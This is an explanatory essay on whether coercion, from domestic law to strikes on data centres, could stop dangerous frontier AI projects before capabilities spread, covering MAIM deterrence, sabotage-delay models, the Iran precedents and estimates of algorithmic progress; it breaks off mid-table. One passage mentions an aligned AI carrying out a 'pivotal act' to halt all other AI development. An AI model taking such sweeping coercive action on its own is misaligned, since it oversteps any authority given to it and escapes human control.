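# The closing window for feasible preemption as frontier AI capabilities spread

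## Preemption against AI projects and the argument that its time is limited

In debates about advanced AI, preemption means coercive action, from a court order to a missile strike, that stops an AI project before it does harm. The project might belong to a company, a government or a smaller group. Some writers on AI safety and national security argue that preemption is feasible only while a few well-resourced developers can build the most capable models, and that the chance will pass as more developers catch up. They borrow from older debates about nuclear weapons, but their argument depends on facts specific to how developers build AI models and how people use them afterwards.

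### Training and running a frontier model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers set these weights by running the model on enormous quantities of data, repeatedly measuring how far its output falls from the target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is the training compute. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, usually with the weights fixed.

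Both kinds of work run on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), but training takes far more of them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. The research group Epoch AI gives similar figures of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running copy.

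Two recent hardware tests show how much more hardware it takes to train a large model than to run one. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training a model of two trillion parameters on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. Even at that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would last about three months. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports running a model of 397 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, as Barnett notes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

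Running a business or a large automated workforce takes far more computing power than running one copy of a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computing power on each task, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if every task takes a hundred times as much, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A small group with a stolen model would therefore command far less labour than the developer it stole from, though one copy might be enough for some harms.

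A dangerous model is easier to stop during training than afterward. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and if it never finishes, there is no model to contain. The finished model is a file, and Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads copies of its weights across many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all.

### Preemption and prevention in law

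International lawyers use the word "preemption" more narrowly. In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, Deeks (2015) sorts states' claims for striking first by how near the expected attack is. Anticipatory self-defence responds to an attack that is about to happen, and it must satisfy a test that grew out of the 1837 *Caroline* incident, under which the need to respond must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Pre-emptive self-defence responds to a specific course of action that looks likely to turn into an attack before long. Preventive self-defence responds to a serious future threat when nobody knows when or where it will emerge.

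Many states and scholars accept anticipatory force and some defend preemptive force, but few think that a state may lawfully use preventive force without UN Security Council authorisation. Karl Mueller applies the same distinction to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not.

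How early a state may strike in self-defence has never been settled. Deeks describes one school that would let a state strike in the last window of opportunity for an effective defence, if the adversary has both the capacity and the intent to attack. States have reacted inconsistently to early strikes. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 drew an international outcry, but its bombing of a nearly complete Syrian reactor in 2007 drew almost no comment. O'Meara finds in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* that states still share no definition of imminence.

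Most military action against an AI project would probably count as preventive rather than preemptive. A company that trains a model may have no wish to attack anyone, and the harm could come from an accident or from a stranger who misuses the model years later. Even the last-window reading, the most permissive of those that stop short of prevention, requires an intent to attack. The sense of preemption that matters for AI is broader. It covers action against distant threats as well as near ones, and it includes measures that involve no force between states, such as an order to a domestic company.

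### The means of coercion and the parties who might use them

Law is the mildest means of preemption. A government can forbid companies in its territory to train models above a certain size, or order them to withhold a finished one, but its orders have little effect abroad. Denying chips can hinder projects in other countries too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI chips to the enriched uranium in a nuclear programme, and propose export licences, inventories and inspections to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

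"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts rougher methods against a rival great power. It describes an escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. It argues that the shared fear of such sabotage already restrains the great powers, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Mueller's list of possible targets in Kreps and colleagues is wider, ranging from chip factories to the researchers and investors themselves. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to hide or deny may achieve less.

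The effects of coercion also vary. Sabotage that ruins a training run mostly delays the developer, who can repair the damage and start again. Chip controls aim at denial, keeping the capability out of a rival's hands for as long as the policy lasts and the rival finds no other supply of chips.

A state is the obvious party to preempt an AI project, because it has courts, customs officers, intelligence agencies and armed forces. In one scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the US government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development everywhere. A leading developer is a less likely candidate because it has no legal authority over its competitors, though it could lobby a government that does. Mueller mentions in passing that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals.

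The remaining candidate is an aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what its operators intend, acting for a state or a developer. Some alignment researchers have discussed using such a system for a "pivotal act", a step after which nobody could build dangerous AI. The system might be able to do things its operators could not do alone, but somebody has to build it first, and by then other developers may be close to the same capability.

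### The feasibility window

The feasibility window is the period in which coercion could still keep a given capability out of every dangerous project, with consequences the acting party would accept. Each capability has its own window, so the window may have closed for models that write convincing spam while it remains open for models that can design a pandemic virus. The window also depends on who is acting, because a government that would sign an export ban may refuse to risk a war. Coercion has to succeed against every dangerous project, since stopping nine out of ten leaves one that can still do the damage.

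Writers on war also use the window metaphor to describe a motive that arises from a shifting balance of power. A state that sees a rival gaining on it may prefer to fight while it is still the stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a bid for AI dominance could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They cite as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than when it is trying to prevent one.

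The motive for preemption may not coincide with its feasibility. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies go first and then follow quickly, in which case they would have no reason to attack even if an attack would work. Conversely, if somebody posted the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model online, governments might be more desperate to act than ever, but thousands of copies would already be out of reach.

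### The argument in five premises

Most parts of the following argument appear in the work of Barnett and Scher, though no single author is responsible for this version of it. Barnett and Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.

1. Some AI projects could build a system that causes a catastrophe, and coercion could stop them. The class of dangerous systems is wider than it sounds. Barnett includes any model that could do catastrophic harm directly, any that could substantially help to build such a model, and any that somebody could modify to do either. A model whose only alarming skill was AI research would qualify.

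2. Coercion is practical only while few developers can build such a system. Barnett and Scher think that AI projects are probably easy to see and to sabotage as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, "but this situation could change".

3. The number of developers who can build it is growing. Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Followers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and chips are reaching more owners. Open-weight releases save everyone else the trouble of training from scratch. The premise concerns a fixed level of ability, and it is compatible with a frontier that only the richest can afford: Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three companies could stay far ahead of everyone while thirty others reached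 the level at which those three had first become dangerous.

4. This growth is hard or impossible to reverse. Barnett grades the changes that would weaken governments' hold on AI. Governments could still repair a failure of chip monitoring or a lack of credible deterrence. Tracking down chips after they have spread would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. Somewhere along the way lies a point of no return, after which no acceptable cost would bring restraint back.

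5. Clear evidence of danger may come too late. Nobody knows what abilities a model will have before it has gone through training, or how many untracked chips would be too many. The cheapest time to stop a dangerous model is before training, which is also when there is least to show that it would be dangerous.

These premises don't settle what anyone should do, which depends on when the evidence arrives. Suppose that the evidence will persuade a government at date *E*, and that preemption will stop being feasible at date *C*. If *E* comes before *C*, the government can sensibly wait for the evidence and then act. If *E* comes after *C* and the government insists on clear evidence, coercion will no longer be possible by the time its own standard justifies it.

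One response is to act earlier. The harsh version is to lower the standard of proof and stop projects on suspicion. A milder version is to try to delay *C* so that a later government still has the choice. Barnett recommends milder measures, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, and says explicitly that they do not amount to a halt.

The opposite response is to abandon preemption for adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a capability once many people have it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published a strategy called AGI Rideout that leans towards adaptation. The strategy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Another proposal, "defensive acceleration", is to invest heavily in technologies that favour the defender.

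The five premises alone do not establish either conclusion. Those who favor acting earlier must also show that false alarms, including strikes on projects that would have proved harmless, would do less damage than waiting, while those who favor giving up must show that people can live safely in a world where many hold the capability. Barnett and Scher doubt that people can, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

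## Why coercion needs few, visible and slow-to-replace targets

The claim that coercion works only against a small number of developers rests partly on the fact that the chance of stopping every project falls as the number of projects grows. Suppose a government has a 95% chance of stopping any one AI project, and that each outcome is independent of the others. Its chance of stopping all *n* projects is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 86% for three projects, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty.

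Stopping a project once may not end it, because the developer can start again. If three developers each try again every year for five years, the government has to succeed fifteen times, and its chance of doing so is 0.46. Stopping ten such developers every year for five years is as hard as stopping fifty developers once. The last column of this table gives the success rate a government would need against each project to have a 90% chance of stopping them all once.

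| Projects | Chance of stopping all of them once | Chance of stopping all of them five times running | Success rate needed per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.08 | about 3 in a million | 99.8% |

Later attempts may also be harder than earlier ones. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would stay viable as each side strengthens its defences and uses up its methods. If the chance of stopping each project fell from 0.95 in the first round to 0.85 in the second and 0.75 in the third, the chance of stopping three projects in all three rounds would be 0.22, compared with 0.63 at a constant 0.95.

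A government is more likely to stop every project if the projects share a weakness. If fifty developers all depended on one chip factory, and the government had a 95% chance of closing it, its chance of stopping all fifty would be 0.95. Suppose instead that the government has a method that is 90% likely to be sound, and that a sound method stops each project with probability 0.99 and a flawed one with probability 0.59. The average success rate is still 0.95, but the chance of stopping all fifty is 0.54, compared with 0.08 if the outcomes were independent. The expected number of escapes is 2.5 in all three cases, but escapes tend to cluster when the projects share a weakness. Links between projects can also hurt the government, since a raid on one may warn the others to hide.

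The 0.95 figure is only an illustration. The real rate depends on whether the government can find and reach a project, how soon the developer can replace what it loses, and whether the government can bear the response.

### Finding and reaching the equipment

A government can meet these conditions fairly easily when it gives orders to companies on its own soil. It knows who the large developers are, its courts have power over them, and they are unlikely to resist with force. Projects abroad are harder to stop, and the case for coercing them rests largely on the size and scarcity of the equipment they need.

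*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, estimates that the leading American training runs use about 100,000 GPUs, citing xAI's Memphis site as an example. It anticipates clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. If the trend continues, training a single frontier model will take millions of GPUs by 2030. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that data centres of this kind are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily.

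Most of this equipment is in a few countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Another estimate puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14%. But a country with far less computing power can still concentrate its chips on one project, and CSIS thinks China has enough GPUs to match the largest American training runs. On these numbers, a government that wanted to stop all frontier training would have to deal with at least two nuclear powers.

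Chip production is even more concentrated. At most about ten plants make the most advanced AI chips or package them with their memory, and the most important belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Almost every frontier developer depends on them, which makes them the closest thing in AI to the shared weakness in the example above.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. Probably not all of them could build a catastrophic system soon. But if a dozen could, and a government had an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all twelve would be about 54%.

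### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the vulnerability of these sites could help keep the peace. Their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. A state that alone had such a system might develop new weapons fast enough to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to do so, and they would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to begin.

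The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states act before the feared system exists, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to be temporary, and hope it would hold back destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

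The original proposal aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own and designing their successors. It calls for states to make clear which steps would bring which responses, and to accept inspections. It would also have them build data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians. More unusually, states would avoid protecting their own projects too heavily against sabotage, because a rival might see an invulnerable project as a bid for domination.

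### Whether a rival could see enough

Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that the United States and China could monitor each other well enough for coercion to work. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may be poor measures of progress, since a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data. He points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model, R1, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

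American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence, and set off a needless sabotage campaign. Or they might miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing until it was too late. Better spying would reduce both errors, but Arnold notes that the same spies could steal the secrets they found, and that the state being spied on would have trouble telling monitoring from theft.

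In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is visible and unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so no single step obviously calls for an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a similar objection to using intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research, as a red line. AI already speeds up AI research, and the speed-up will probably grow smoothly. By the time AI systems were doing all the research, a rival might have very little time left to notice and respond.

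Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

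That last reply fairly defends MAIM against the charge of causing the danger, but it does not show that MAIM is feasible. A government cannot stop a project it cannot find, whoever is to blame for the secrecy. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and would need a credible threat to obtain the inspections. The state could instead threaten targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but it would then be threatening a much wider conflict.

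Barnett and Scher point out that relying on sabotage would also require security at the leading projects to be good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to follow the work and interfere with it. Few companies would choose that level of security, and a serious theft would push them to improve it.

### Whether the attacker could bear the response

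Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would be believable. Most people regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. China's leaders would have to be very sure that American superintelligence was near, and would leave them at America's mercy, before they risked such an attack. Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

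Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can work. But if the threat of nuclear retaliation protects America's power grid from Chinese hackers, it may protect America's data centres too. A government wanting to escape MAIM could explicitly extend the threat to cover them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation against any sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than living under MAIM without clear rules.

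Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift as governments understand the stakes. They point out that few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. They also expect attackers to begin with minor, deniable disruption and increase the pressure in steps. A state that ignored every step would reveal its intentions, which would make harsher action easier to justify.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether a determined state would give in. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that halts its programme under threat loses the same thing as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would still have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They also think a threat against especially risky methods could steer the state towards safer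 ones.

Protecting frontier projects would also narrow the attacker's options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. The attacker would no longer have the small, deniable measures that were supposed to begin the escalation.

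American planning for such a confrontation still seems to be at an early stage. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research organisation, recommends rehearsing an American attempt to keep China from building human-level AI. Officials could then work out what would prompt such an attempt and what form it would take. CNAS also cautions that the arrival of human-level AI may not be a distinct or observable event.

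### How long the damage would last

Even a successful attack achieves little if the developer recovers in a month. MIRI says that developers measure a model's performance constantly during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a saved copy from before the attack. Malware that destroys hardware also has limits. Stuxnet, the best-known example, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but by MIRI's account it affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, who could cut the power once they noticed something wrong.

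In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. None of the attacks, including physical ones, halted AI development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

One analyst has tried to estimate the delay with a model of physical attacks on computing power. The model starts with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and the effective compute needed to train it. Effective compute combines the operations chips perform with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The analyst takes the growth of the world's stock of chips from a published forecast, and each country's share and its division among clusters from Epoch AI's data. Algorithms improve according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,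 in which more computing power speeds up research. The analyst then removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later it reaches the milestone.

The mildest of three scenarios is an attack on either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing computing power causes little delay, because each year's supply of new chips is larger than the last and soon makes up the loss. Destroying the few advanced chip and packaging factories can cause a delay almost ten times as long, if the attack comes early, while most of the chips the country will need are still unmade.

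In the middle scenario, the attacker strikes data centres and factories together. This doesn't lengthen the maximum delay by much, but it keeps attacks useful for longer, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more heavily on new ones. The most extreme scenario adds a continuing campaign in which the attacker destroys 90% of the country's computing power, then 90% of what comes online each month. This slows AI research the most, but it would amount to an open-ended war.

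In all three scenarios, an attack during the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Overall, the analyst estimates a delay of one to five years. Earlier attacks achieve more because the supply chain matters more at that stage and there are fewer sites to hit, but governments would also have the least evidence to justify them then. By a conservative count, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, and one site may contain several buildings that need separate strikes.

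The defender can also recover part of the loss without making new chips, by pooling the computing power it has left. A country's chips are normally divided among competitors, and the leading developer uses much of its share to serve customers. If the government took over 90% of the surviving computing power, and of everything built later, and gave it to the leading developer for research alone, this would almost cancel the effect of the middle scenario. After a lighter attack on the supply chain, that developer could even end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, might frighten the American government into a crash programme to pool its chips.

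The model's assumptions could make attacks look either less or more effective than they would be. The defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule, although investors might be reluctant to pay for buildings that keep getting bombed. The attacks hit only chips and factories, and leave out power stations, researchers and the threat of economic collapse. The model also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If research moves more slowly, a given attack should cause a longer delay. On the other hand, the model takes the percentage of chips destroyed as given, and doesn't estimate the odds of destroying that much in the territory of a nuclear power. China's share of chips is partly guesswork because the data are sparse.

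Who the attacker is also affects whether coercion is feasible. China would have more targets to hit than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to strike at a distance. China also depends so much on foreign chips that wrecking the American supply chain would badly damage its own.

If the model is even roughly right, having few targets is not enough for lasting denial. The model covers attacks by one state on only one other, and the attacker still gains only a delay. *Against racing to AGI* also considers it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, though it gives no numbers. A delay of a few years might still be valuable to a government with a plan for using it. But the government would have to strike again when the delay ended, and training might by then be spread over more sites.

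### The nearest tested case

Nobody has bombed an AI project to prevent superintelligence, so the precedents come from attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel had nearly ideal conditions when it attacked Osirak in June 1981. The target was a single French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in one raid. Iraq never brought the reactor into operation, but it turned to enriching uranium in secret at several sites, with a much larger staff. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found a programme that foreign intelligence agencies had largely missed. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one, but the new facilities were much harder to find than the reactor.

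Israeli officials later worried that Iran would not offer such an easy target. Around 2012 Ehud Barak, then defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its facilities would be so dispersed and deeply buried that an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme. Israel's deadline for attacking could therefore come well before Iran had a bomb. The United States would have longer to act, because it had heavier bombs to use against the Fordow enrichment plant, which Iran had put inside a mountain. American aircraft dropped those bombs on Fordow in June 2025.

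According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day Israeli and American campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the facilities damaged in 2025 or 2026. Large industrial plants can evidently be slow to replace, at least when a country expects further attacks.

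The IAEA has been unable to verify what became of Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The weights of a finished AI model would be even harder to account for because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. A stolen model also needs only a modest number of chips to run, whereas Iran would have to enrich its uranium further to reach weapons grade.

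The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to see. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran has told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have never visited the remaining plant at Isfahan. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

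One round of bombing was not enough for the attackers either. President Trump said that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the Iranian programme, yet on 28 February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, and Trump cited keeping it from developing nuclear weapons as a major reason. By October the war had raised fuel prices and become a liability for Trump's party in the midterm elections. The United States accepted these consequences to stop a country that had no nuclear weapons, whereas China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

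## How falling training costs add capable developers

Falling training costs make it harder for a government to stop every dangerous AI project, because more developers can afford to start one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two early examples. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

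Part of the fall in training costs comes from cheaper hardware. The number of operations per dollar that machine-learning GPUs offer has doubled about every two years. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method and data that reduce the number of operations a given ability requires. In image recognition, better algorithms alone halved that number every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

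### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how money becomes AI performance in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *h*(*i*) operations, and the training method turns those operations into a model with performance *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so reaching a fixed *p* takes a smaller *i* each year (the access effect), and a developer who keeps spending the same *i* gets a higher *p* (the performance effect). Both ideas come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data instead of computing power.

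Three developers might reach an ability that appears once performance passes some threshold: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist. At first none of them can. As efficiency improves, the leading company crosses the threshold first and has a monopoly for a while. Later the mid-sized firm crosses it, and eventually the hobbyist does too. By then the leading company is far ahead and may have found other abilities that nobody else has.

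Leading developers also raise their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3, even though the cost of matching GPT-3 had fallen. Leaders keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement would hardly be useful, so a latecomer who reaches that level has effectively caught up.

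A dangerous ability will therefore probably appear first among a few big spenders, who are the easiest developers to find. The access effect then gives other developers the ability as training costs fall. The time a government has for preemption before the ability spreads depends mainly on how fast those costs fall, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

### Three-, six- and sixty-fold

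In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what recent models can do comes from later stages that teach them to reason at length and use tools, so the figure is best read as a historical estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar 2025 guess, about fourfold a year, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

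*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate at about sixfold. It combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and models that score as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The growth of *b* over time gives the rate of progress. The weak point is the estimate of *k*, the return on extra compute, which is based on only twelve models in Meta's Llama family.

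Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes frontier progress, the improvement in the best models due to better algorithms, from catch-up progress, the reduction in the compute that a later developer needs to match an existing model. Catch-up may be faster because the later developer knows the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to produce training data. The catch-up rate is the one that matters for counting preemption targets.

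Scher measured catch-up directly, using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how the compute required fell over time. It fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data.

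The individual lines vary widely, with one falling twofold a year and another about 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments thought this made the method unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the steep slopes. Removing both lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16. Other problems are harder to correct for. Developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models also do more computation when they answer, so some of the apparent saving in training is either illusory or offset by extra computation in use.

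Scher's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 200-fold. The critic's own forecast, for the year to September 2026, was about 13-fold. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses nearly the same direct method and gets a median of about tenfold, though Ho and colleagues trust this result less than their main one. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the compute to train.

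All of these rates are for training, whereas Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, is for running a finished model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about threefold after they allowed for competition and cheaper hardware. Cheaper inference makes a stolen or downloaded model more useful to whoever has it, but it doesn't enable new developers to train one.

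### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

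This doesn't necessarily mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, followed by a huge leap. He mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. In any case, the data cover only one company's newest models. They are evidence of the performance effect, but provide little evidence of how cheaply a follower could reproduce last year's model.

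Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4 took more than 10^25 in 2023. Some of the best models in the world three years later therefore took less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

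Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in ability, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run. Later training can also improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as it did for Claude Sonnet. In Anthropic's figures, reported by 机器之心, three successive versions, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279, while their score on a broad capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

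In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish worded it on X, covers most of the year's models, so the largest, Fable and Mythos, could have used more.

### A worked example

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years, and it will take log 100 / log *r* years to fall by a factor of 100.

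At the speed reported in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, 10^26 operations take about 26 million chip-hours, or about three months on 12,288 chips. The last column of the table assumes that a chip-hour costs $4 and that hardware prices fall no further.

| Operations needed | Years until then at 3-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 20-fold | At 60-fold | Chips needed for a three-month run | Cost of the run |
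|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,288 | $105 million |
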